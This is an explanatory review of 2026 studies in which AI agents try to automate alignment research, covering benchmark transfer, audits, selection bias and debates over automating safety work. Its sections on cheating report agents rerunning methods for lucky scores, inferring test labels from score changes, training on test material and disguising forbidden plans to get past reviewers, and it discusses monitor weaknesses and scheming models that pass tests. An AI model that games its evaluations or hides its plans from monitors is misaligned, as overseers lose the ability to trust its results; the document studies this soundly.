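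Accounts differ on which method this was. According to the technical post by Wen and colleagues, it was the posterior-label method, which estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be right and had scored 0.78 on the small models. Anthropic's summary describes the tested method as the agents' "most effective method", and The Decoder reported that the winning method had failed. The technical post is the better source because it is more specific. If it is right, the method behind the 0.97 result appears not to have been tried on a production model.

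The posterior-label method starts from the untrained model's estimate of which reply is better. On the production data, those estimates were too weak to correct the labels. Suppose the teacher labels reply B as better on a type of pair it labels correctly only 55% of the time. If the untrained model gives A a 70% chance of being better, the method favors A over the teacher's choice. If the untrained model gives A only 52%, A's chance comes out at 47% and the teacher's choice stands. When most of the model's estimates are that close to even, the method trains on much the same labels it started with.

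Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to elicit the model's full capability. They asked it only for an immediate choice between A and B, and didn't try letting it reason first or scoring longer continuations instead of a single letter. They also tested only one idea, so their result is weak evidence that the agents' methods can't work on production models. It more strongly supports the conclusion that developers need to check a method again on each new model. Both April failures happened where a method relied on poor judgments from the untrained model.

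Model size also affects which methods the agents find. In April, approaches that used reinforcement learning or in-context learning (where a model learns a task from examples in its prompt) mostly failed, because the small models weren't capable enough. Wen and colleagues think these approaches might work on larger models, but agents that search only on small ones would discard them.

### Held-out benchmarks and larger models

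In August, Chen and colleagues chose for each failure a held-out benchmark that tests the same mechanism in different material. The deception tests all concern models that lie under pressure. Chen and colleagues treat lying on instruction as a different problem, which the same training might not fix.

How far the new material is from the old varies a lot, as these five failures show:

| Failure | What the agents optimized | Held-out benchmark | Larger model |
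|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | Three parts of MASK | DeceptionBench, with new incentives to deceive | Gemma-2-9B (4.5 times the size) |
| Prompt injection | Open-Prompt-Injection and two Tensor Trust tests | InjecAgent, where the model uses tools | Qwen3.5-4B (2 times) |
| Sycophancy | Two parts of SycophancyEval, and ELEPHANT | SYCON-Bench, where the user pushes back over several turns | Qwen3.5-4B (2 times) |
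| Power seeking | Text-adventure games from MACHIAVELLI, and InstrumentalEval | Other MACHIAVELLI games | Phi-4 (4.7 times) |
| Privacy violation | ConfAIde, PrivacyLens and part of PrivaCI-Bench | The part of PrivaCI-Bench about GDPR, the EU's data protection law | Phi-4 (3.7 times) |

The power-seeking and privacy tests are closest to the originals because they come from benchmarks the agents had already worked on.

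On all ten failures, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. If each method were equally likely to help or hurt, this would happen about once in a thousand times. This is good evidence of some transfer, but beating the untrained model is a low standard, and Chen and colleagues show the size of the gains only in a bar chart, without giving the values.

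For each failure, the researchers picked the leading method with the best held-out score and used it to train a model 1.8 to 4.7 times the size of the original. Most of the methods train a model on its own output, so only the procedure carries over, and the larger model has to generate new examples. The gains on the held-out benchmarks persisted in the larger models. These results may slightly overstate how well the methods work, because the researchers had used the same benchmarks to help choose them.

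The largest jump in size is from Llama-3.2-3B to Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters and comes from a different developer. It therefore tests a change of model family as well as size, as do four of the ten pairs in Chen and colleagues' chart. Three others only go from two billion parameters to four billion. No method was transferred to a model with more than 14 billion parameters. The week-long searches used models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, but they don't test transfer because the agents developed new training for those models directly.

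### Audits by conversation

The best test of transfer in the main August experiment is Petri, the tool in which one AI model tries to provoke another into misbehaving. Nobody used Petri's scores to choose a method in that experiment. The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, gets a description of the failure and invents new scenarios, in conversations of one, three or five turns. Sonnet 4.6 is also the judge, and rates the worst behavior in each conversation from 1 (safest) to 10.

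The agents' methods made the models safer on almost every type of failure and at almost every conversation length, with the same pattern in larger models. Chen and colleagues give exact figures for two failures, both from three-turn audits. The prompt injection score fell from 8.7 to 2.1, 86% of the way to the best possible score. The deception score fell from 7.5 to 5.7, only 28% of the way.

The two methods had closed similar shares of the headroom on their benchmarks, 79% and 82%. So a method with a high benchmark score may repair the problem almost completely or only modestly. Part of the difference may come from how the judge scores. A model that lies once in three turns gets a bad rating, whereas a benchmark gives credit for each honest answer. Still, most readers would expect a better audit score than 5.7 from a method that closed 82% of the headroom on deception.

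### Optimizing a single benchmark

Did the methods transfer because the agents had to improve several benchmarks at once? To find out, Chen and colleagues gave one team a single prompt injection benchmark to optimize and then tried its winning method on three others. The chart in their first edition has these results:

| Benchmark | Headroom closed |
|---|---|
| Open-Prompt-Injection (optimized) | 70.9% |
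| Tensor Trust, extraction | −11.9% |
| Tensor Trust, hijacking | 2.0% |
| InjecAgent | 69.4% |

The method did almost as well on InjecAgent as on the benchmark it had trained for. Chen and colleagues leave this result out of their discussion, and it doesn't fit their conclusion from the two Tensor Trust results that the method was specific to one benchmark. One possible reason for the difference is that InjecAgent and the training benchmark both hide the attack in material that the model has to process. Tensor Trust uses attacks from an online game in which players try to get a password out of a model or persuade it to let them through. The method may only work against the hidden kind of prompt injection.

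This also weakens the held-out result in the main experiment, which used InjecAgent as its held-out benchmark for prompt injection. A method here did very well on InjecAgent but failed two other tests of the same problem, so success on one held-out benchmark can't show that a repair is general. The main experiment's winning method has better support because it also improved the Tensor Trust scores and did well in the Petri audits.

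The result was clearer for the three jailbreak teams that each optimized a single benchmark. Each team had eight agents, and the three teams trained and scored 453 methods in total. The median agent's best method closed 69.3% of the headroom on HarmBench, 24.2% on JailbreakBench and 79.2% on StrongREJECT. Chen and colleagues then tested each team's winning method on three benchmarks the team had not worked on. Each winner's average change in score was within 0.03 of zero, with one benchmark improving and two getting worse.

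Chen and colleagues recommend that agents optimize for as many benchmarks as possible, much as Wen and colleagues suggested after the April study. That is sensible, but nobody has tested how many are enough, for example by comparing two benchmarks with five. The InjecAgent result suggests that the choice of benchmarks may matter as much as the number, because a second benchmark that tests the same kind of attack may add little.

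### Little extra safety near the top of the leaderboard

If benchmark scores were a good guide to safety, the highest-scoring methods should also do best in the audits. Chen and colleagues checked this for two failures. They ranked every method that passed the capability gate and had a score above zero, then audited four methods from different points in the ranking, with 100 conversations each. Lower scores are safer:

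| Method | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom of the ranking | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Around the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

On prompt injection, the method in the middle of the ranking improved results by 6.2 points, compared with 6.6 for the winner. On deception, the middle-ranked method did slightly better than the winner, though the difference was within the margin of error. The deception method near the bottom of the ranking made the model significantly worse than no training, even though the method's benchmark score was above zero.

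Chen and colleagues offer three possible explanations for the apparent leveling off. One is that once a method does well enough on the benchmarks, further gains on them no longer correspond to anything the audit measures. Another is that the models are already about as safe as they can get, given their small size and 30 minutes of training. The third is that the gains never level off, because each doubling of the benchmark score brings the same improvement in the audit. Going from 10% to 20% of the headroom would then help as much as going from 40% to 80%, which looks like leveling off on a chart with a linear scale.

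We can't tell from the data which of these explanations is right. On prompt injection, the middle method already scored 2.5 on a scale where 1 is the best score, so the winner had little room to do better. On deception there was plenty of room, which makes the lack of further progress more worrying. But the margins of error are about 0.6 points either way, so the deception winner could be anywhere from 0.7 points safer than the middle method to 1.1 points less safe. Auditing many more methods from the top half would reduce this uncertainty. Using the same methods to train a larger model for longer would help test the second explanation.

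The benchmark score did not predict which method would do better under Petri in either of the two searches with a novelty filter, which is another reason not to read too much into differences between high scores. On sycophancy, for example, the method that did worse in the audits came from the search with the higher score, 34% against 23% at a similar stage.

### Claude Sonnet 5 trains an early Claude Opus 4.8

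The August study also includes one experiment on a frontier model. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 try to fix alignment failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 saved partway through training. This version had received some initial training with alignment-relevant data, but not most of Anthropic's production alignment training.

The experiment was meant to test whether a model could help align a more capable successor. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one measure, Sonnet 5 scores 156 and the checkpoint scores 158. Because the two models are so close, the experiment provides little evidence about whether a much weaker model could do this.

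Sonnet 5 worked on all ten failures together, because a fix for one can make another worse. For instance, consistency training, which trains a model to answer the same way with or without pressure, can reinforce the model's existing bad tendencies. To limit the resources each attempt used, Sonnet 5 could only create training data, not change the training method. As in the week-long searches on open models, Chen and colleagues scored the attempts with Petri and rejected those with unwanted side effects such as over-refusal.

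In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions. The best one used about 2,400 examples, built from simple templates and public datasets, and closed 65% of the safety gap. The released version of Opus 4.8 closes 72%.

In this test, agents searched for a method directly on Opus 4.8 instead of transferring one from smaller models, so the result doesn't show that the methods in the rest of the study would work at this scale. It does suggest that having agents search for methods can work at this scale. A developer might do better to have agents search on the model that needs fixing than to import a finished method, which Anthropic tried with Sonnet 4. But the two tests involved different problems, so they can't be compared directly.

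The comparison with the released model also favors Sonnet 5, because it optimized the score in a Petri audit and the 65% comes from the same kind of audit. Anthropic's production training presumably had much broader aims. In the main experiment, Petri was the independent check on what the agents had optimized, but Chen and colleagues report no such check here. Held-out tests could have shown whether the new model was safer in general or had mainly learned to do well in these audits.

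It is also unclear whether the improvement would last. The released model's score reflects all of its training, but Anthropic acknowledges that nobody tested whether the agents' gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which could undo some of them.

### Two claims about efficiency

Chen and colleagues and Anthropic both call the Opus 4.8 result very efficient, but they compare it with different things. Chen and colleagues write that it took two to three orders of magnitude less data than published methods for training open models. Their examples are Tülu 3, which used roughly 300,000 preference pairs, and Llama 2-Chat, which used over 1.4 million human comparisons. Those totals are about 125 and 580 times the number of examples Sonnet 5 used.

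Anthropic's summary says the solution was "roughly 15,000 times more efficient than our production alignment procedure". It doesn't define efficiency, but the same sentence begins by giving the number of training examples. If the comparison is based on that number, the production procedure uses about 30 to 36 million.

Both claims compare a narrow task with a much broader one. The data for Tülu 3 and Llama 2-Chat had to make those models helpful as well as safe, while Sonnet 5 only had to reduce ten known failures in a model that already had some alignment training. Chen and colleagues caution that their result doesn't apply to alignment as a whole. The figure of 2,400 examples also covers only the winning solution, not the data for the dozens of attempts Sonnet 5 made along the way.

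## How much can selection and cheating inflate the scores?

The best score from a long search is usually too high, even if every agent follows the rules. Suppose agents try 150 methods, each of which would close 50% of the safety headroom on average. The measured scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points, so about two thirds of them fall between 47% and 53%. The highest of 150 such scores is on average 2.65 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning method seems to close about 58%, 8 points more than it really does.

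More attempts make this selection bias worse, though slowly:

| Equally good methods tried | Average inflation of the best score |
|---|---|
| 4 | 3.1 points |
| 10 | 4.6 points |
| 150 | 7.9 points |
| 1,000 | 9.7 points |

The bias is smaller when some methods really are better than others, because the winner then usually leads for a good reason. If σ is the standard deviation of the noise, τ is the standard deviation of the methods' true quality, and both are normally distributed, the expected inflation for 150 methods is

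inflation = 2.65 × σ² / √(σ² + τ²)

With 3 points of noise, the inflation is 7.9 points when τ is 0, 5.6 points when τ is 3, and 2.3 points when τ is 10.

### The August leaderboard

Three points of noise is plausible for the August scores. If training raises a model from 50% to 80% on a 200-question benchmark, the sampling error in its final accuracy is about 2.8 percentage points, or 5.7% of the 50-point headroom it started with. Averaging three such benchmarks reduces the error in the overall score to about 3.3 points. All the methods answer the same questions, so they share some of this error, and the shared part doesn't affect which method scores highest. Random differences between training runs add more error.

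Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias but don't estimate its size. The methods in a search varied a lot in quality, which suggests a fairly small bias. Late in a search, though, many methods were variations on the leading one, so the top methods were probably much closer in quality. If the noise is about 3 points, the winning scores are probably 2 to 8 points too high.

That is small compared with the 59% of headroom that the best methods closed on average, but it matters for close comparisons. The best human idea for each failure was the highest-scoring of only about four, and the team trained each idea with three random seeds (numbers that determine the chance elements of training). If the team averaged the three results, the noise falls to 1.7 points and the inflation to about 1.8. Selection could then explain up to six of the 14 to 20 points by which the agents beat the best human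 idea on deception.

Repeating the whole search doesn't remove the selection bias, because each score in the agents' 85% average for deception is the best of many. It would be better to retrain each winning method with new seeds and score it on questions not used in the search. The held-out benchmarks and Petri audits provided new questions, and the improvements on them varied widely.

### Unlimited submissions in April

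The April agents could request scores without limit, so they may have made far more than 150 attempts. But luck alone can't plausibly explain their lead over the human researchers. For the best of 1,000 independent scores to reach 0.97 by luck when a method's true PGR is 0.23, the scores would need a standard deviation of about 0.23. With a 20-point gap between teacher and ceiling, that is 4.6 points of accuracy, roughly the standard error of a test with 100 questions. The April test drew on four datasets and was presumably much larger.

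This calculation assumes independent tries, but an agent can also build on earlier lucky results. In the most extreme case that Wen and colleagues describe, an agent trained a model with many random seeds, kept the one that scored best, used it to train the next generation of models, and repeated the process. Part of such a gain is real, because some seeds do produce better models. The rest comes from fitting the test, and the scores alone aren't enough to determine how large each part is.

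### How the April agents cheated

Agents also raised their scores in ways that bypassed the research problem. On math, they found that the most common answer to a problem was often correct. On coding, they worked out which programs came from the same language model and which of these groups contained more correct programs. They also ran the programs to see whether they worked, although the student model was supposed to learn to judge them.

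A high PGR reached this way is not evidence about weak-to-strong supervision, and the method would not help a developer whose problem lacks the same shortcut.

The team kept chat preference as the main task because it has no program to run and no set of answers from which to pick the most common one. But agents also found two ways to cheat that could work on any task with a scorer. They picked lucky seeds, and they used changes in the score to infer the correct labels of the five test questions they were least sure about. On a test with 1,000 questions, five extra correct answers would add at most half a point of accuracy, or 0.025 to PGR with a 20-point gap. That would hardly change the result, but an agent that used the second method more widely could learn many more labels.

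None of the researchers had predicted any of this. When they patched the environment, the agents found new ways to cheat. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely strict, around ten over hundreds of hours of work. With any practical limit, the agents rationed their submissions and cheated in the same ways.

Wen and colleagues don't list the disqualified entries or say whether picking a lucky seed was enough to disqualify a method, so the 0.97 may still partly reflect a lucky seed. The same method scored 0.94 on math, which is reassuring because the researchers kept the method fixed there and only tuned its settings.

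### Thirty-nine flagged methods in August

For the August study, a monitor searched the record of every attempt, including the agent's written reasoning, for signs of cheating. It read the records in pieces because they were too long to process at once. Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed each suspicious record in full and confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%). Chen and colleagues excluded those 39 methods.

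| What the agent did | Methods | Share of the 39 |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted an unchanged method again, hoping for a luckier score | 26 | 67% |
| Built training data that imitated a benchmark's format | 10 | 26% |
| Disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer | 8 | 21% |

The counts add up to more than 39 because some methods belong in more than one category. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it got there through a lucky rerun of a method that already worked well, not through imitation or disguise.

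Rerunning a method to get a higher score deliberately exploits selection bias. One agent accurately called it "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". An agent that makes a trivial change to the leading method and submits the result exploits chance in much the same way, and the rules allow that. Excluding the 26 reruns therefore removes only a small part of the selection bias.

Some of the cheating was aimed at the capability gate rather than the safety score. One agent planned to use training examples resembling those in IFEval, the gate's instruction-following test, and to describe them to the reviewer as generic. Training on such examples could help a model pass the gate even if it got worse at following other kinds of instructions.

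### What the defenses stop

The August setup prevented much of what the April agents had done. Agents submitted trained models, so they could no longer change one answer and watch the score, or solve the questions themselves by some other means. The operating system blocked their access to the held-out data, so protecting it didn't depend on the agents obeying a rule. The evaluator also scored only code that had passed review, which made it harder to train on test questions.

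These defenses don't reduce selection bias. Neither does the rule that agents finalize their papers before seeing a result, because a team can still write 150 honest papers and report the luckiest of the 150 results. The defenses also don't catch honest mistakes that have no effect on any score.

The cheating monitor has two weaknesses. It runs on the same model as the agents, so it may fail to recognize a trick as cheating for the same reasons they would. It also relies on agents writing down what they are doing. The August agents often did so, in one case explaining how they would defend a doubtful template if the reviewer objected. Chen and colleagues say that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that an agent more intent on its score could tamper with the scoring or hide unfavorable runs.

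The monitor found cheating in 2.4% of methods, but the true share could be higher. If the monitor missed half of the cases, the true share would be about 5%. The overall rate matters less than whether any of the ten winning methods involved cheating, because a trick that works is more likely than a legitimate method to be among the winners. Ten methods are few enough to check by hand.

### How well can a model spot cheating?

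*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested AI monitors on research records that contained cheating. Its benchmark, HackBench, has 169 records from 13 machine learning tasks, one of which uses the April study's environment. In 41 records, the agent had cheated on its own. In the other 128, the researchers had a language model insert cheating commands and adjust the later output to match. Half of the records have 264 or more commands, and typically only one command per record is part of the cheating.

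The monitor had to identify the exact commands. Li and colleagues measured precision, the share of flagged commands that really were cheating, and recall, the share of cheating commands that the monitor found. The F1 score combines the two and runs from 0 to 100:

| Monitor | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.7 | 72.6 | 64.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.8 | 68.6 | 53.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 58.7 | 54.6 | 52.5 |

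Opus 5 was the best of the eight models tested. Opus 4.8, which did the monitoring in the August study, missed almost half of the cheating commands in an average record.

The monitor didn't necessarily miss almost half of the cheating in August, because disqualifying a method only requires detecting that something is wrong, which is easier than finding every command involved. The inserted commands were also covert, whereas the agents in August often explained their plans. HackBench can't measure how often a monitor flags an honest agent, because every record in it contains cheating. The results are a good reason not to rely on a single AI monitor, especially if agents become less open about what they are doing.

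### Cheating in other automated research

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a task similar to the August one. Each agent had ten hours on one GPU to train a small model to do well on a benchmark, such as a set of math or coding problems. The rules forbade training on the test questions and submitting a different model. An AI judge checked the code, and any run it flagged received the untrained model's score.

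The judge flagged 23 cases of training on test material, by five agents. Claude Opus 4.6, the model behind the April agents, had the highest overall score and was flagged 12 times in 84 runs (14%). Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat, but their evidence is weak, because Gemini 3.1 Pro came a close second and was never flagged.

PostTrainBench's 14% and the August study's 2.4% aren't comparable. A PostTrainBench run could include several rounds of training, while the August figure covers single methods whose code a monitor had to approve before training. So the difference doesn't show that Opus 4.8 is more honest than Opus 4.6.

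Some of the violations may have been mistakes, though intent makes no difference to the score. One public dataset has a part labeled "train" that contains the test questions, and GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly trained on it. In another run, the same model acknowledged that it was not allowed to generate training data with an outside model, then did so more than four hours later. Rank and colleagues think the rule was probably no longer in the text the agent could see. The August agents began every attempt in a fresh session with the rules in their briefing, which should make forgetting less likely.

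*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) measured how large the inflation can get. The study planted a shortcut in the public test data of three prediction tasks and left it out of a hidden test. In one task, the labels were random, so no method could honestly be right more than half of the time. On this task, runs that AI judges classed as cheating scored a median of 25 percentage points higher on the public test than on the hidden one, compared with half a point for the other runs. The judges could see both scores, so the size of the difference probably influenced their verdicts, but an agent could still appear to be right about three quarters of the time on random labels.

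Across all three tasks, the judges classed 57% of runs as cheating. Opus 4.6 had the highest rate of the seven agents, at 76%. These rates don't apply to ordinary research, where nobody plants a shortcut. "Cheating" is also a harsh word for some of the runs. One shortcut was to predict a result from earlier results for the same user or device, which is normal practice if the same users will return. In half of the runs, the agents hadn't been told that this was forbidden.

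In BAITBENCH, an explicit rule against such shortcuts reduced the rate at which agents took them only from 60% to 54%, and it had no significant effect on four of the seven agents. Li and colleagues, by contrast, found that agents rarely cheated when the instructions prohibited it. The choice of model may explain part of the difference. Li and colleagues used GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2, and the largest fall in BAITBENCH was for GPT-5.4, from 62% to 38%.

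For six of the seven agents, the record showed awareness of the problem in at least 88% of the runs that both judges classed as cheating, which helps a monitor that reads the agents' reasoning. Kimi K2.5 showed no awareness in 47% of its cheating runs. In those runs, a monitor would have had to recognize the problem from the code and results alone.

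## What about safety research that no benchmark can score?

The agents in both 2026 studies could work towards a score because people had already done part of the research. They had decided which problem to study and found a way to measure progress on it. Much of the remaining work in AI safety has no such measure, including three tasks that affect whether a developer can safely release a more capable model:

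- **Choosing which problem matters.** A team with limited computing power may have to choose between reducing sycophancy in today's models and studying how future models might hide their goals. No test tells the team which choice was better.
- **Judging whether a model is scheming.** A scheming model covertly pursues a hidden objective. It might behave well whenever it recognizes a test, so a good score fits both a scheming model and a harmless one. Developers also can't put the model in a position to do serious harm just to see what happens.
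- **Combining many findings into one safety assessment.** A developer may have benchmark scores, audits and studies of the model's internal workings. Someone has to decide how much each result counts and how likely the model is to be safe overall.

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), written by a team at the UK government's AI Security Institute, calls such work "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks". A fuzzy task has no clear criteria for success, but that alone doesn't make it hard to supervise. Most people couldn't define exactly what a bus looks like, yet they can reliably tell whether a photo contains one. A task is hard to supervise when human judgment about it is systematically wrong, because then people's approval doesn't show that the work is correct.

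Even tasks that seem to have a clear score require judgment. An agent that searches for misbehavior in another model has to decide which behaviors to look for, how to build the test scenario and how to interpret an ambiguous reply. A poor choice in any of these can make the score misleading.

### The bootstrapping argument

People who are optimistic about automating this work often argue that human researchers don't need to align a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person) themselves. They only need to build an AI that is as good at alignment research as they are and that they can trust. That AI can then work on aligning its more capable successors.

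Leike made this argument in *Alignment is not solved* (2026), three months before the April study he co-wrote. He thinks a human-level AI researcher would be much easier to align than a superintelligence, because alignment researchers could read and understand its work. He argues that if people could eventually work out how to align a superintelligence, a human-level AI researcher could too.

Part of his optimism comes from recent models. In automated audits like those run with Petri, Anthropic's models improved a lot between May and November 2025. Fairly simple additions to the training data reduced harmful actions by models working as agents to almost zero.

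Leike also thinks researchers can already measure progress in much of the field, using PGR for weak-to-strong supervision and automated audits for production models. In areas without a measure, they could write a detailed marking scheme, let agents optimize against it, and revise it until it is hard to exploit.

Leike admits that research taste may be difficult to automate. He suggests that developers could train models on examples of good research judgment. They could also let agents try many ideas, keep the interesting results and have agents replicate those many times. Even if people still had to make the decisions that depend on taste, he expects them to get far more done once agents handle the engineering. He estimates that such decisions currently take up only a very small fraction of his field's research time.

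Wen and colleagues hope to solve this more directly by training models to judge fuzzy work through weak-to-strong supervision, with people's imperfect judgments as the weak labels. Nobody could compute a PGR for such work, so developers would have to trust the method because it had worked on other tasks, but the April methods transferred unevenly.

### Experiments first, concepts later

The philosopher Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, bases his optimism on how people evaluate different kinds of research:

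| Kind of research | How people evaluate it | Example in alignment |
|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | By a quantitative metric | Reducing a measured rate of sycophancy |
| Normal science | By experiments and predictions, sometimes with mathematics | Testing whether an oversight method helps people catch errors |
| Conceptual research | By thinking and arguing about it | Identifying threats that nobody can test for yet |

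The April and August studies belong mostly in the first row. Carlsmith thinks a lot of alignment research belongs in the second, alongside biology and physics. Scientists in those fields also have to decide whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean, but they can test competing interpretations with further experiments. Those fields have made clear progress this way, so he thinks people should also be able to evaluate this kind of alignment research when AI does it.

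He also expects help from companies that want to automate research in fields such as biology, because they face similar problems in judging AI's work and have a strong incentive to solve them. But those solutions might arrive too late for alignment, and an evaluation good enough for a commercial product may not be good enough when the stakes are much higher.

Carlsmith worries more about conceptual research, because people have long argued about philosophy and predictions of the distant future without settling many of their disagreements. He therefore wants to automate the empirical work first and use it to improve how people evaluate the conceptual work. For example, agents could run many experiments on whether a debate between two AIs helps a judge reach the right answer, or develop better tools for examining how a model reaches its conclusions.

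Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can build a trustworthy human-level AI researcher without major conceptual advances that nobody can test. But he acknowledges that showing it is safe would be partly a conceptual task, because someone has to combine different kinds of evidence into an accurate estimate of the risk. People would have to do this for the first such system before they could safely rely on its help. If they got the estimate wrong, they would be entrusting later safety research to a system they shouldn't trust.

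### Why agents' errors may be harder to catch

Bowkis and colleagues argue that this plan could fail even if no agent tries to sabotage it. Agents and people could together produce a convincing safety assessment that is wrong, and a developer could release a dangerous model because of it. Human research contains errors too, but the team gives five reasons why reviewers may find errors in AI research harder to spot:

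- **Optimization for approval.** Training on human feedback rewards work that looks right to people. It discourages the errors that reviewers notice, so the remaining errors tend to be ones they miss.
- **Unfamiliar mistakes.** An agent might put a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", where the model under test can see the name. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer may not think to check for it.
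- **Correlated work.** Copies of one model share the same weights and training data, so they are likely to make the same mistakes.
- **Volume.** Agents can produce far more research than people can read carefully. A larger body of work can also contain more hidden connections between results.
- **Arguments that people can't follow.** Aligning a superintelligence may require concepts that no human reviewer understands.

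The last problem hasn't appeared in the work described so far. Wen and colleagues could check the April agents' methods fairly quickly. But agents in both studies tended to settle on similar ideas, which is an early sign of correlation. The checks in the August study also weren't independent of the agents. Claude models proposed the methods, reviewed the code, looked for cheating and judged the audits, so a blind spot they share could have affected every stage.

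Bowkis and colleagues cite AI developers' tests of models on impossible coding tasks as evidence that current models produce unreliable work. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of attempts. But the developers caught these cases, so we can learn little from them about errors that get past reviewers. Bowkis and colleagues don't measure whether reviewers miss more errors in safety research done by AI than in safety research done by humans. Their five reasons are plausible, but they don't show how large the problem is.

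In most sciences, later work corrects mistakes that reviewers miss. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, and physicists abandoned the idea after experiments and a better theory contradicted it. A mistaken safety assessment could do much more harm, because the developer might discover the error only after releasing a dangerous model.

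### How correlated evidence produces overconfidence

A safety assessment can be wrong even if every paper it uses is sound, because it can combine them badly. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new model isn't scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how models behave. If that theory is wrong, all ten may be wrong.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose there is initially a 50% chance that the model is scheming. Each paper describes a different test that never raises a false alarm but misses a scheming model half the time. All ten tests find nothing.

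If the tests miss independently, a scheming model would pass all ten with a probability of 0.5¹⁰, or about one in 1,000. By Bayes' rule, the chance that this model is scheming is now

0.5¹⁰ / (1 + 0.5¹⁰) ≈ 0.1%

Now suppose that all ten tests look for signs of scheming in the model's written reasoning. There is a 10% chance that a scheming model would keep its plans out of that reasoning, in which case every test misses. Otherwise, each test independently misses about 44% of the time. Any one test still misses half of the time overall, because 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.44 ≈ 0.5, so each paper looks exactly as reliable as before. But a scheming model would now pass all ten tests about 10% of the time, and the chance that this one is scheming is

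0.1 / (1 + 0.1) ≈ 9%

Someone who treated the papers as independent would underestimate the risk by a factor of about 90. More papers of the same kind would make the mistake worse:

| Papers that find nothing | Chance of scheming if the tests are independent | Chance of scheming if they share the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% |
| 5 | 3% | 10% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 9% |

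With the shared assumption, the risk never falls below about 9%, however many papers the agents write. Adding one test that doesn't depend on the model's written reasoning would lower it to about 5%, even if that test also misses half of the time.

Once people know about a shared assumption, they can allow for it. Safety engineers have methods for mapping how pieces of evidence depend on each other, and Bowkis and colleagues suggest adapting them. But these methods can't include a dependency nobody has noticed, and a group of papers can share a weakness that doesn't show up when someone compares them in pairs.

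### Replies, and what they leave open

One way to reduce these problems is to keep people in charge of the measurements. Bowkis and colleagues warn that if agents design a metric and then optimize against it, any flaw in the metric will affect all the research that follows. The division of labor Chen and colleagues propose avoids this by leaving the benchmarks to people.

But people still have to decide what the scores mean. The best August method for deception did much better on its benchmarks than in the Petri audits. Chen and colleagues saw this difference because they measured deception in a second way. A scheming model might recognize both kinds of test and pass them.

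Leike would reply that people can read the work of a human-level researcher. This should help as long as reviewers have time to read carefully, and once they notice a recurring mistake, they can tell the agents to avoid it. Reading the work helps less with mistakes that reviewers tend not to notice. A researcher can easily check an agent's report that an experiment lacks a control group, but has to review the whole experiment to check a report that nothing is missing.

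Replicating important results many times, as Leike also suggests, would remove many results that were due to luck. It wouldn't help with the shared assumption in the example above, because every replication would look for scheming in the same place. Another option is to base the assessment on a few key papers, which makes the connections between them easier to understand, but if an agent picks those papers, people have to trust its judgment about which ones matter.

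Developers could instead try to train agents to do fuzzy tasks well. Bowkis and colleagues discuss two approaches, neither of which they consider ready:

- **Train on an easier task and hope that the skill carries over.** An agent could learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests, then use what it has learned to design a better one. But if the existing tests don't really measure honesty, the agent may learn the wrong lesson, and nobody can score its new test to find out.
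- **Use scalable oversight.** These are methods for helping people supervise work they couldn't judge unaided, often by breaking it into smaller questions. Some of the smaller questions still require difficult judgments, such as how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a much larger one. Existing methods also have no good way to combine answers that depend on each other.

Leike agrees that this is unsolved. He writes that Anthropic made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025, although its scalable oversight work focused on them for much of the year. So the disagreement is mainly about whether people can make the remaining judgments themselves while agents do everything else.

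Leike's point that these judgments take little time only weakly supports his side, because a one-hour decision can determine a team's next six months of work. But he and Carlsmith make a good case that agents can do much of the experimental work, where people can check a surprising result with another experiment. Their case is much weaker for the final safety assessment, which a developer may not be able to test before acting on it.

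### Agents on unpublished research questions

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested how well current agents make such judgments. The agents worked on questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. At least one author of each original paper graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would.

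One question, from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, was about the personas, or characters, that language models adopt and how well people can control them. This question is fairly close to safety research. The other was how to design a method that warns when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data that differs from the data it learned from. The grades measure the quality of two AI research papers, so they aren't scores for safety research.

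Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had $3,000 to spend on the model, separate funds for GPUs and full internet access. The agents could also send drafts to several AI reviewers. Kirgis and colleagues fixed a software bug during the runs, extended the deadline from five days to six and asked for a more readable final draft, but gave no advice about the research.

The original authors rejected both papers:

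| Criterion | Personas | Data shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |

The agents could handle the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty GPU setups and ran hundreds of experiments, although nine of 11 surveyed collaborators had expected before the runs that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The reviewers also thought the agents' initial hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

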